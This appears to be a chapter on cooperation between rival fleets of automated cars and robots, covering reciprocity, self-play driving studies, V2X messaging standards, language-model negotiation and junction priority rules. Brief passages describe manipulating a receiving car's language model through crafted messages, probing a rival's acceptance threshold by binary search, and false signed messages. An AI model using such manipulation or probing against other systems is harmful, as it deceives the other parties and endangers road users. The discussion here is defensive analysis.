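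Private cars rarely meet each other often enough for reciprocity to work. Suppose a city has 500,000 cars, and each has 20 encounters a day with randomly chosen cars in which one of the two must give way. Two particular cars then meet about once in 68 years. Between two fleets of 1,000 cars each, there are a million such pairs, so cars from the two fleets meet about 40 times a day. Commuters who share a route meet more often than random cars do, but reciprocity still suits companies much better than individual cars.

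Reciprocity can work even when fleets respond slowly. If a company takes a month to notice that a rival has started defecting, the rival gains 2 points per meeting during that month and loses 2 per meeting afterward, so it ends up behind if the two fleets share the city for more than another month.

Frequent meetings make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. If both fleets always defect, neither gains by changing alone, however often they meet. Cooperation can also unravel if one company announces the day it will leave the city. On the last day, neither fleet has anything to lose by defecting, so cooperating the day before earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The incentives that sustain cooperation can also help two fleets collude to keep a third out of the station bays.

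A fleet that retaliated against a rival by blocking junctions would also delay everyone else there. Reciprocity is better suited to favours that a company may lawfully withhold, such as leaving a gap for a merging car, sharing the location of a parking space or helping a broken robot.

### Remembering favours

To return favours, a company needs to know whose machine it met, record what happened, and recognise a defection.

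In a review of cooperative vehicles, Loke suggests giving cars a "social memory". A car would record its dealings with other cars, label some of those cars "car-friends", and return favours when it could. Cars might take turns to give way, or defer to one another over parking spots. Over time, these relationships could become a network of trust through which cars exchange information and solve problems together.

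The idea is a sketch, and the figures above suggest that single cars are mostly the wrong place to keep the memory, since a car could wait 68 years to repay a favour. The idea fits better where the same machines meet daily, such as residents' cars in one garage or delivery robots working the same block. In a fleet, all the cars can share one record, and because they usually run similar software, an encounter with one also helps predict how the others will behave. But the company can change that software overnight, so a record from May may be a poor guide to its cars in June.

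Reputation could extend reciprocity to private cars. If every car could look up how another had treated third parties, a car that pushed in would soon meet others that could check its record. This would require a register of where cars have been and what they did there, which many owners would dislike. Rivals would also have a motive to file false complaints. Loke warns about false messages and about coalitions that exclude outsiders, and cites research in which the chance of correct message delivery fell to its minimum once the share of malicious vehicles passed a threshold.

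Recognising a defection may be the hardest part of reciprocity, since a car that refuses to reverse out of self-interest looks the same from outside as one whose software has judged reversing unsafe.

### One mistake and a long feud

Under permanent retaliation, a single misread action ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which a fleet starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. It sustains cooperation only if the chance of meeting again is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for permanent retaliation. Below 2/3, a fleet would gain by defecting once and accepting its punishment at the next meeting, getting 5 and then 0 instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation.

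Suppose fleets A and B both play tit-for-tat, and one of A's cars enters a full junction to make way for an ambulance. B's software mistakenly records this as a defection, so B's car enters a full junction next time. A's software copies that, B's copies A's, and the fleets take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lead both fleets to defect every time. Over a long enough period they average 2.25 points, however rare the mistakes are.

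Forgiving some defections shortens the cycle of retaliation that follows a mistake. If each fleet ignores a random quarter of the defections it sees, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. The fleets are still hard to exploit. When meetings are frequent, a rival that always defected would average 2 points against such a fleet, and one that defected every other time would average just under 2.9, while cooperating would earn it 3. If the fleets forgave more than a third of defections, defecting every other time would earn more than cooperating.

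In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) ran 25 strategies, including forgiving tit-for-tat, against one another in a wide range of repeated two-player games. Only the S++ algorithm was among the best on every measure and at every length of game. It switches between simpler strategies according to whether each can meet a payoff target learned from experience. S++ did not reliably establish cooperation with people, but people did no better with one another.

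The researchers then let the machine send and receive cheap talk, which is non-binding and free to send. In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against one another and against this version, called S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the machine. S# made more threats and gave less praise than people did, and many players could not tell that it was a machine.

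Two copies of S# cooperated considerably more than two people did. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many players broke off cooperation that was already working, and almost always ended up worse off, while a sizable number failed to do what they had said they would. S# rarely did either. This is encouraging for rival fleets, whose software can be just as steady. But each player in the study faced one partner throughout and saw every move correctly. Reciprocity is harder on a street, where machines can fail to identify each other or misread each other's actions.

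### Learning to cooperate from scratch

Machines that learn by trial and error can fail to learn to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. Early in training they act more or less at random, so a cooperative move often fails because no other machine cooperates, and they learn to avoid it.

In 2017, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed that one considerate learner can help a group out of this trap in Stag Hunts. At the fallen branch described earlier, a selfish robot should push only if its partner pushes more than 75% of the time, but the threshold is 37.5% for a considerate robot, which counts both robots' payoffs equally. If the partner pushes half the time, a selfish robot therefore learns to take the detour, while a considerate one learns to push. The considerate robot's selfish partner can then discover that pushing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The considerate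 robot's owner also gains, so even a selfish company might train its robots this way.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, asked whether traffic can improve when cars have no such concern for others. They simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long, on which automated cars made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The automated cars learned when to change lanes, and their reward was their own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. The human-driven cars followed a standard rule.

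Traffic shows what the researchers call "collective rationality" when it settles into an equilibrium where neither automated nor human-driven cars are slower, on average, than they would be if the automated cars also followed the standard lane-changing rule. The trained automated cars changed lanes less often, bunched together and tended to keep to the middle and left lanes. Human-driven cars changed lanes more often and tended to move right. In the model, automated cars follow one another at a gap of 1 second, compared with 1.5 for human drivers, so bunching frees up road space. The maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles an hour in each lane, and the researchers estimate that human drivers got 65% of the benefit.

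The result is weaker than the name suggests. All the scenarios met the standard only when a speed loss of up to 4% counted as no loss. Human drivers never lost more than about 1%, so the larger losses fell on the automated cars, which were supposed to be self-interested. The "equilibrium" was a period of at least 20 seconds in which speeds and gaps stayed steady, which doesn't establish that no car could gain by driving differently. The researchers also penalized lane changes partly because these disturb other traffic, so the reward wasn't purely selfish.

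This is coordination in the sense used earlier. The cars sort themselves by lane in a way that may suit nearly everyone, but the study doesn't show that any of them passes up a chance to gain at others' expense. All the automated cars also share one neural network, as if one company owned them, and Chen and colleagues leave traffic with several companies' cars to future work.

### What real lane changes look like

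*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examines 7,636 lane changes that Waymo's cars recorded in several American cities. It looks at both the car changing lanes and the car it moved in front of.

An algorithm divided the cars in each role into two groups by how they moved, and the researchers labelled the gentler group "cooperative". Cooperative lane-changers took about 4.6 seconds to cross over, compared with 3.6 for the others, and crossed at a shallower angle. Among the cars behind, the cooperative ones ended up about 5 metres per second slower, while the others sped up.

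| Share labelled cooperative | Waymo cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Behind the lane-changer | 33.1% | 26.1% |

Gentle driving is often pro-social, but these measurements can't establish that a driver gave anything up for a shared result. A car behind may slow down to make room or because the light ahead has turned red, and a driver who changes lanes slowly may just be timid. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the terms they use are open to interpretation.

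The researchers also estimated each driver's payoffs by finding the values that best explained how drivers behaved. By these estimates, about 4% of lane changes were a social dilemma for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. Their definition of a social dilemma is broader than the one given earlier and includes Stag Hunts, and they judge each driver's position separately. Their tables show only 33 events that were a dilemma for both cars at once, all between human drivers, and only one of these was a Prisoner's Dilemma for both.

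If these estimates are roughly right, repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas are a poor model of ordinary lane changes. But the data include only successful lane changes, so they omit cases where a driver closed the gap and kept the other car out, which is where a dilemma seems most likely. The researchers also warn of inaccuracies in the recordings and present the study mainly as a demonstration of method.

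They then simulated how behaviour might spread. Each car on a grid followed one of two strategies, always cooperating or always defecting, and tended to copy neighbours of its own kind that were doing better. Cooperation among all cars rose in every scenario, but it hardly changed among automated cars when they made up only a fifth of the total and the cars never changed places. This spread of cooperation isn't reciprocity, because no car could respond to how another had treated it. The recordings contain no encounters between two automated cars, so the researchers assumed that such cars would treat each other as they treat human drivers. The standoffs in Austin are a reason to doubt that assumption.

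### Courtesy from 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Researchers can generate encounters between automated cars in simulation. In self-play, a machine learns by practising against copies of itself, as programs have done in chess and Go. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used this method at Apple to train a driving program without recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In their simulator, Gigaflow, the cars covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

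Up to 150 road users share each simulated map, and one neural network controls them all. Each receives a reward only for its own driving. It gains reward by reaching its destinations and staying in its lane, and loses reward by crashing, running red lights or stop signs, or driving jerkily. The weights on these goals vary at random, so some cars are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. No car can detect another's weights or destination.

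The cars learned several habits that looked courteous. They took turns merging, got through crowded junctions that had no traffic lights, and sometimes cleared gridlock. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. Early in training the cars crashed, and later only those on the right got through. After about 90 million kilometres, all of them merged reliably.

These cars can't be returning favours, since their network keeps no memory of earlier encounters. They give way because pushing in would probably cause a crash or a jam. The situation is closer to the nose-to-nose standoff, where each car does better if one of them yields, than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation is also easier because every car runs the same network and so follows the same learned convention.

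That convention need not be one people would recognise. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a much smaller network in a similar way on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. The reward did not penalise cars for ignoring the lines, and the cars had developed their own order for who went first.

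The cars were also less considerate to people than to one another. They stopped 39% of the time for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. When passing a stopped vehicle on a benchmark route, a car sometimes met oncoming traffic controlled by different software. Both vehicles braked, and neither then tried to clear the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their program relies too heavily on others' cooperation. Careful cars could only partly protect themselves from careless ones. During training, nearly half of all collisions involved a car with a very low penalty for crashing, although only about a fifth of pairs would include one by chance.

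*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Programs trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never crashed into cars that drove like them, but more training alone did not make them equally safe around cars that followed a different rule. The paper describes Gigaflow's random mixture of driving styles as an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

A less demanding remedy is to use a small amount of human driving data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a model of how people drive on 30 minutes of recordings, then penalised their driving program for straying too far from that model. When they tested the program among cars that replayed the movements of real drivers, the share of trips in which it was at fault for a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Collisions between copies of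 the program also became rarer.

Rival companies might arrive at a common convention without any agreement by learning from human habits, since all of them can record the same streets. However, the replayed drivers could not react, so the test measures only how well the program fits in with what people were already going to do. A standoff between two companies' cars is harder because each car's best move depends on what the other does next.

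## How machines tell each other what they intend and reach agreement

When one company's car can't predict what another's will do next, the two could exchange messages about their planned movements. Radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or people is called V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything". It can provide information that a car's sensors can't, but it doesn't give the car's owner a reason to help others.

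### From "here I am" to "do this"

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), usually called J3216, provides engineers' main vocabulary for this subject. It divides cooperation between machines in traffic into four classes.

In status-sharing, a machine reports its own state and what it currently senses. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, describes this as "Here I am, and here is what I see." Intent-sharing adds what the sender plans to do. In agreement-seeking, a machine also proposes what others should do, and they can accept or reject the plan. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) contrasts "What I want you to do" with "What I plan to do."

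In prescriptive cooperation, an authorised party directs particular vehicles and they comply. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this party can be a transport authority or a fleet's control centre directing its own vehicles. A dispatcher who moves two of a company's own cars is therefore an example of prescriptive cooperation.

SAE uses "cooperation" more loosely than most people would. A car that broadcasts its speed counts as cooperating, even if it never gives way to anyone. Messages about status and intent mostly help machines coordinate, and a machine that receives a request for agreement can refuse it. Radioing a promise to wait would not resolve the social dilemma at the crowded junction.

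Messages help far more when the machines only need to agree on an order. At the narrow doorway, one robot can propose to go first and the other can accept, so both get more than the 1.6 points that selfish robots averaged without communicating. If both propose to go first at the same moment, they need a way to break the tie, such as each waiting a random time before trying again.

### One merge, message by message

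Suppose robotaxi A is on a ramp and robotaxi B, from another company, is in the freeway lane A must join. Each is 200 metres from the merging point and travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), so both will arrive in 8 seconds. A noise barrier hides them from each other until 3 seconds before they reach that point.

To join 1.5 seconds behind B, A brakes steadily from the moment it detects B or receives a message from it. With T seconds left, A has to cover 25T metres in T + 1.5 seconds, which requires braking at 75/(T + 1.5)² metres per second squared.

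| A's first information about B | Braking needed | A's speed on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors, 3 seconds before | 3.7 m/s² | 30 km/h |
| Late message, 6 seconds before | 1.3 m/s² | 54 km/h |
| Prompt message, 8 seconds before | 0.8 m/s² | 62 km/h |

Joining at 30 km/h would be dangerous, so a careful car without messages would slow down before it could see anything. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by the European telecoms standards body, reports that road users who are unsure what others will do drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps, which makes traffic less efficient.

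In Europe, B would send its current state in a cooperative awareness message. A hazard warning reports an event, such as a broken-down car just beyond the merge. A collective perception message lists things that the sender's sensors have detected but that have no radio. Without this message, A may plan to merge into the space occupied by an ordinary motorcycle following B. The collective perception message is probably the most useful of the three in mixed traffic, because one equipped car can report many unequipped ones. ETSI classifies all three as status-sharing.

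Suppose vehicle A is merging into the lane of car B, which is about to move to the inner lane. Until B starts to move over, its awareness messages show only that it is holding its lane at 90 km/h, so A brakes unnecessarily. If B broadcasts its planned path, A can keep its speed. Indicators also signal intent, but less precisely. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), which examines a merge of this kind, notes that the receiver gets a better forecast but has limited influence on what the sender decides. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) implemented intent sharing on real cars with commercially available radios.

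If B plans to stay in its lane, A can ask it for a gap with a manoeuvre coordination message. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes how such an exchange works:

1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second.
2. A sends a request to B.
3. B responds.
4. A confirms, and B starts to carry out the plan.
5. Both cars report their progress, with B sending a message every 100 milliseconds, until the manoeuvre is over.

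All messages after the first step carry both cars' identifiers and a number for the manoeuvre, so that cars don't confuse two agreements made in the same place. ETSI also lets B begin by offering a gap, and lets a car answer a proposal with a different one. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes a less formal method in which no car sends an acceptance or refusal. A broadcasts the path it prefers, and infers B's answer from the path that B broadcasts next.

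A machine needs to know another's plans before it asks for anything. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) argue that coordination succeeds only if vehicles have accurate information about one another's intentions. Otherwise, a vehicle might request a gap that was about to open anyway.

The exchange still depends on B's willingness, which requires software that gives weight to A's time or a company that expects the favour back.

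A roadside controller could instead tell B to slow down. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed this way and how to test it in simulation or on a test track. *CoSafe* (2026) proposes a more limited version, in which a roadside unit monitors all the automated cars but sends a new path only to those it flags as unsafe.

The standards bodies differ on how binding such directions are. In the SAE definition that FAME reproduces, prescriptive cooperation doesn't depend on the receiver's willingness, because the parties have already agreed to obey. In ETSI's description, receiving cars check the message first, and the manoeuvre begins only once every car it needs has accepted. A city with the right agreements could therefore end a standoff between robotaxis from rival companies under SAE's definition, but one of the cars could still reject the manoeuvre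 under ETSI's.

### Lost, late and refused messages

If B agrees to open a gap but A never receives the reply, each slows down for the other and both lose time. The confirmation step prevents this because B waits for A's confirmation before slowing. But the confirmation can get lost too, and then A heads for a gap that B is not opening. B could acknowledge the confirmation, but that acknowledgement could also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain that they agree.

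Cars can check whether another car is actually carrying out an agreed manoeuvre. ETSI points out that the other car's ordinary awareness messages show this, so they serve as implicit acknowledgements. A car that needs another to open a gap should therefore stay able to brake until the gap exists. The SAE definition of agreement-seeking similarly requires every participant to drive competently whatever the others do.

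Sending repeated progress reports instead of a single confirmation also guards against lost messages. If each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, ten reports in a row will all be lost only once in 10 billion times. In practice, losses tend to come together, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal, so the true risk is much higher.

A car can partly make up for late messages by extrapolating from the last one it received. But if vehicle B starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared just after sending vehicle A a message, A's estimate of B's position is 1.5 metres off after one second and 13.5 metres off after three. Prompt messages can also contain errors, and ETSI warns that a car with an inaccurate estimate of its own position may appear to be in the wrong lane.

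A quick refusal does little harm. If A holds its speed for 2 seconds while it waits for an answer and B then refuses, A has 6 seconds left and has to brake at 1.3 metres per second squared instead of 0.8. A can avoid most of this increase by starting to slow down while it waits.

An explicit refusal makes reciprocity easier. Without messages, a company whose car wanted to merge can't tell whether another company's software ignored the car or didn't recognize that it wanted to merge. A log of the request and refusal shows that the software received the request and declined it, but not why.

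### Negotiating in ordinary language

Fixed message formats can express only what their designers anticipated. Since 2025, several research groups have tried using large language models to let cars negotiate in ordinary language. *SafeCoop* (2025), which examines the safety of such systems, cites work suggesting that cars can often cooperate using language without exchanging sensor data. The experiments below all took place in CARLA, a driving simulator.

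In *LangCoop*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two cars send each other written messages describing what was in view, where they were going and what they planned to do. They scored each car from 0 to 100 by how much of its route it finished, with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. The two cars scored 14 and 11 without messages, 35 and 43 with written messages, and 15 and 31 when they exchanged camera pictures instead. Each written message was 1.8 kilobytes, about 4% of the size of the pictures.

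Cars that score 14 and 11 on their own drive very poorly, so better ones might gain much less. The benefits can also be uneven. When one car used a stronger language model than the other and they exchanged text and pictures, the stronger car's score rose from 17 to 52, while the weaker car's rose only from 11.5 to 12.6. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these models need a lot of computing, but they didn't measure how long the cars took to produce and interpret messages.

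In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared negotiating cars with a stronger baseline, in which cars settle conflicts by fixed rules based on traffic norms. In 92 tasks where two to eight cars had conflicting routes, the negotiating cars completed 80% without fault, compared with 72% for the rule-based cars.

| Type of task | Negotiation | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 72% | 72% |
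| Merging | 92% | 90% |
| Changing lanes | 50% | 25% |

Nearly all of the gain came from lane changes, perhaps because traffic norms make it clearer who should go first at junctions and merges. Negotiation also depended on the software first sorting the cars into small groups with conflicting paths. Without this step, the cars kept stopping and covered only about a tenth of their routes. In the full system, a faster program keeps driving while the language models negotiate. In the merging tasks, accounting for the models' delay reduced the overall driving score by 6.6%.

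Negotiating cars can get stuck much as the cars in Austin did. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left and a car going straight, each of which proposes that the other yield. If each offers only one plan per round, they may repeat the same two plans indefinitely. In *CoLMIN*, a language model produces several joint plans in each round, and an evaluator scores each one. Negotiation ends when a plan scores high enough or the rounds run out. The system raised the success rate in lane changes by 13%.

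*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains the language models controlling cars to choose what messages to send each other. After a failure caused by poor teamwork, the models discuss what went wrong and agree on a strategy for next time. On a highway merge, cars trained with these discussions succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 33% for cars that could communicate but had no training.

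Exchanging messages didn't reliably help other cars. Cars that each learned only from their own experience merged slightly better without messages. At a highway exit, untrained cars succeeded 66% of the time without messages and 47% of the time with them. Messages were more consistently useful for warning others of things they could not see. This suggests that negotiation depends on both cars interpreting a message in the same way. The trained cars ended up using short signals such as "hold" and "go", which closely resemble the fixed formats that language was meant to improve on.

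The original system took about 10 seconds per decision, but car A had only 8 seconds before its merge. A car at 90 km/h travels 250 metres in 10 seconds. Cui and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate the system. It took about 0.19 seconds per decision in the merge tests, less than 5 metres of travel at 90 km/h, and succeeded in all of them.

Machines can also save time by exchanging internal data instead of words. In *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026), cars send one another part of the data that their driving models produce while processing a scene. This is faster than writing sentences and loses less information. But when a car received all of another's data, it sometimes braked for a hazard that was only in the other car's path. The researchers reduced this confusion by sending only data from the early stages of processing, before the model turns what it senses into a decision.

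The main weakness of this research as a guide to rival fleets is that the cars share a goal. Cui and colleagues assume that the cars cooperate and train them to maximise their joint reward, and the systems of Liu and Huang are also designed for the best total performance. In *CoLMDriver*, any car in the group may act as the evaluator that scores a proposed deal, but a company would be very unlikely to let a competitor's car do that. Language helped these cars find a plan that suited the group, but the experiments don't show what happens when one of them would gain by refusing to agree or sending false information.

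### Robots from several makers in one building

Warehouses have faced a similar problem for longer, because a single site may use robots from several makers. MassRobotics, a Massachusetts non-profit, published a common standard in 2021. Oitzman, who covers the industry for *The Robot Report*, says its main aim was to let robots from different makers work in the same space and share information between their fleet management systems. According to TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces*, each robot shares its location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks, which is status-sharing in SAE's terms.

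Robots that know each other's positions can still all choose the same aisle. Robotics 24/7's *What Is the MassRobotics AMR Interoperability Standard?* reported in 2022 that MassRobotics was working on a second version of the standard to keep too many robots from taking the same optimised route at once. Pigou described the same problem with drivers crowding onto a narrow road.

In 2026, Andrew Singletary of the robotics company 3Laws and Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, led a working group to add intent to it. Singletary gave TechNewsWorld the example of a robot that needs to pass another working in a pharmaceutical plant. The first robot announces where it is heading, and the other replies that it will soon move or that it is staying, in which case the first takes another route. The group is drawing up a common list of tasks that robots can use to describe what they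 are doing. The list needs to be long enough to suit every robot, but makers may find it hard to implement if it is too long. An invitation to an early meeting, *Robot Interoperability for Collaborative Applications*, also mentions communicating uncertainty, which would let a robot signal that it will probably move.

ISO's *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability* (2026), the international version of the standard, was published on 14 October as ISO 21423. It covers messages between industrial robots, their fleet managers and equipment such as lifts and automatic doors. It applies to workplaces where the public is not normally present, excludes public roads, and contains no requirements for safety or navigation. This scope is much narrower than TechNewsWorld suggested before publication, when it presented the standard as useful for anything from warehouses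 to whole cities. The standard therefore does not help two delivery robots that meet on a sidewalk. MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces* describes a September 2025 workshop on this gap, whose organisers included two American standards bodies, NIST and ASTM.

Open-RMF, free software that grew out of work for hospitals in Singapore, lets robot fleets negotiate routes as well as share their status. Each maker's fleet-management software posts its robots' planned routes in a common schedule. When two routes clash, the fleet managers propose alternatives that take each other's plans into account, and a separate program picks the best combination, for example the one that finishes soonest. A fleet can take part even if its maker lets outsiders only pause and restart its robots.

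This arrangement is easier indoors because a hospital can refuse to buy robots that don't connect to its system. No one has quite that power over the robots on a city street, although a city that issues permits comes close.

### Sharing a plan without revealing the software

Singletary says the new framework will convey what a robot is trying to do without exposing its control software. This is possible because a plan is the software's output and does not include the reasoning behind it. Many different programs could produce the message "I will be at this point in 3 seconds", and it does not reveal which sensors the car uses or how it weighs delay against risk.

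Some methods require cars to share much more. *CoSafe* has each car upload its path, processed sensor data and details of its planning, and *LACO* has cars send internal data from their driving models. Companies that guard their software will probably resist both. *LACO*'s method would also be hard to use between brands, because one car can interpret another's data directly only if the two cars' models represent the world in much the same way.

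Even simple messages can reveal over time how a company's software makes decisions. Suppose B's software accepts any request that would delay B by less than a fixed limit, somewhere between 0 and 8 seconds. A rival could send a request that would cause a 4-second delay, then one of 2 or 6 seconds depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After five requests it would know the limit to within a quarter of a second, and could always ask for slightly less. A company could make this harder by varying its limit at random, or by counting how often each rival makes requests and how often it grants them in return.

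Planned paths can also reveal commercial information if they extend far enough ahead. A path for the next half hour would show where a fleet expects to find customers. To merge, vehicles only need to share their paths for the next few seconds, most of which a rival could have observed anyway.

### Why a signed message may still be false

Most V2X systems protect messages with digital certificates. An authority issues a certificate to each approved device, which signs its messages with a secret key. A receiver can check that the signature matches the certificate and that nobody has altered the message. Without this check, anyone with a radio could send a false warning about a broken-down car.

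Checking a message's digital signature and certificate shows that an approved device sent it, but not that its content is true. The sender may have a faulty sensor or be wrong about which lane it is in. Its owner may be lying, or a hacker may have taken control of a car whose certificate is still valid.

Receivers can compare messages with what their own sensors detect. Suppose 95% of signed warnings about a stopped car are true. From far away, the receiving car's camera detects a real stopped car 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 2% of the time. If the camera detects nothing, the warning is still about 80% likely to be true, and the car should slow down. If the camera still detects nothing closer up, where it detects 99% of stopped cars, the probability falls to about 16%. If the stopped car is said to be round a bend, the camera can't check the warning, though warnings are most useful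 in such places.

Reports from other vehicles help if they are independent, so two reports from rival companies would be better evidence than five from one company. Five cars from the same fleet may all repeat the same software error, and one attacker with several stolen certificates can pose as several vehicles.

No sensor can check a claim that a trip is urgent. A receiver can check a promise only afterwards, by comparing it with what the car did. This requires recognising the sender later, which many V2X systems deliberately make difficult by changing each car's certificates frequently so that nobody can track its owner. This protects private drivers but conflicts with the "social memory" of past favours that Loke proposed. A certificate that names the fleet but not the car would preserve most of the privacy and still let companies record how other fleets behave.

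Negotiation in ordinary language adds another risk, because a malicious sender could write a message to manipulate the receiver's language model. A fixed format that allows only a few entries makes this much harder.

### Who sends messages today, and the case for doing without

Europe, the United States and China are all building vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, mostly for simple messages. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the Golf with short-range radios since the generation launched in 2019, so these cars can exchange hazard warnings with one another and with roadside equipment. A dispute over which radio technology to use delayed the United States for years. Its communications regulator settled the dispute in November 2024 by choosing a cellular version, and a federal plan from that year aims to cover 20% of the main highway network by 2028. China chose the cellular version earlier,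 and in 2024 its government picked 20 cities and groups of cities for large trials that connect vehicles, roadside equipment and central computers.

Manoeuvre coordination is much less advanced. ETSI's study, done in preparation for a standard, compared message formats from several research projects. If two carmakers adopted different formats, their cars could broadcast requests but not understand each other's.

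Rival carmakers share some hazard data without direct radio links. In Europe, BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo joined a scheme with mapping companies and governments that uses central servers to pool their cars' warnings about hazards such as slippery roads. There is little sign that robotaxi companies do anything comparable, and their cars reportedly could not exchange messages during October's deadlock in Austin.

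Robotaxi companies have good reasons to rely on onboard sensors, which *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) calls "ego-sensing". Pedestrians, cyclists, older cars and fallen branches send no messages, so a robotaxi has to be safe without them. SAE says nothing in J3216 means that automated driving needs this kind of cooperation to be safe. Radios also add costs and give attackers another way in, and their benefits arrive slowly. If 10% of cars have compatible radios, only 1% of chance meetings between two cars are between cars that both have one.

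This is a strong argument against making safety depend on messages, but a weaker one against using them at all. In the Austin standoffs, the cars got stuck even though their sensors apparently worked.

Robotaxi companies don't have to wait for everyone else to buy radios. A few fleets account for nearly all meetings between robotaxis in a city, so an agreement between two or three companies would cover most of them. A negotiation that takes 10 seconds is too slow for a freeway ramp, but it would help if two cars might otherwise block a street for five minutes. The companies could connect their control centres over the internet without adding anything to the cars, though they would still have to agree on whose car should move.

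## Who goes first: queues, auctions and credits

When vehicles or robots from two companies block each other, the companies need a priority rule to decide which one yields. Programming them all to give way isn't enough, because two cars that meet on a narrow street may both keep reversing.

Almost any rule is far better than none. In the narrow-street example, a deadlock delays each car by 300 seconds, whereas if one reverses, it loses 30 seconds and the other loses 5. Suppose one car's passenger is in a hurry, so each second of that car's delay counts as three. The total weighted delay is then 1,200 seconds in a deadlock, 45 if the other car reverses, and 95 if the hurried passenger's car does. Tossing a coin gives an average of 70, which achieves about 98% of the possible reduction. The choice between rules matters more at busy junctions, where traffic keeps moving under any sensible rule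 and only the order can be improved.

### Reserving a path through the junction

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed replacing traffic lights with a booking system, much like a hotel's. A computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, handles each approaching car as follows:

1. The car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how quickly it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to turn.
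2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them, moment by moment.
3. If the car would need a tile at a moment when another car has reserved it, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which sets the car's exit lane and acceleration.
4. A car without a reservation stays out. It slows down and asks again.

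Cars from every direction can cross the intersection at once, as long as no two need the same tile at the same moment. A lost message delays a car but doesn't cause a crash, because a car doesn't enter without confirmation.

The basic priority rule is first come, first served, so the car whose request arrives first gets the tiles. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) points out that this rule needs the least information of any. Many later systems are based on it, according to *LIDSA* (2026). In simulations with balanced traffic and only automated cars, reservations reduced delays drastically. They were compared with traffic lights, so the improvement probably comes more from packing cars closely through the junction than from the order in which they go.

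A car further back in the queue may request a reservation before the front car does, because it expects to speed up soon. If it reserves tiles that the front car needs, it gets stuck behind that car and has to cancel, and this can happen repeatedly. Dresner and Stone's manager therefore estimates each car's distance from the intersection by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. A car due in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second is about 60 metres away, and a car standing at the line is at zero. Once the manager has rejected a car, it turns down any in the same lane that are further away until a closer one gets a reservation.

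Dresner and Stone also require that every car eventually gets across the intersection, even if the others would be better off leaving it stranded. They argue that cars have no incentive to misstate when they will arrive. Rival fleets might still book slots they may not need, since they can cancel without penalty.

First come, first served ignores urgency, which is its main limitation. Dresner and Stone added priority for emergency vehicles, but their basic rule gives a passenger about to miss a flight the same priority as one going shopping.

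### Bidding for the right to pass

Carlino, Boyles and Stone (2013) suggested in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* that cars bid for their turn to cross an intersection. Their system uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose cars A and B reach a junction together, and going first is worth 3 cents to A and 1 cent to B. Each sends a sealed bid for that amount. A goes first and pays 1 cent, so it gains 2 cents overall. B waits and pays nothing.

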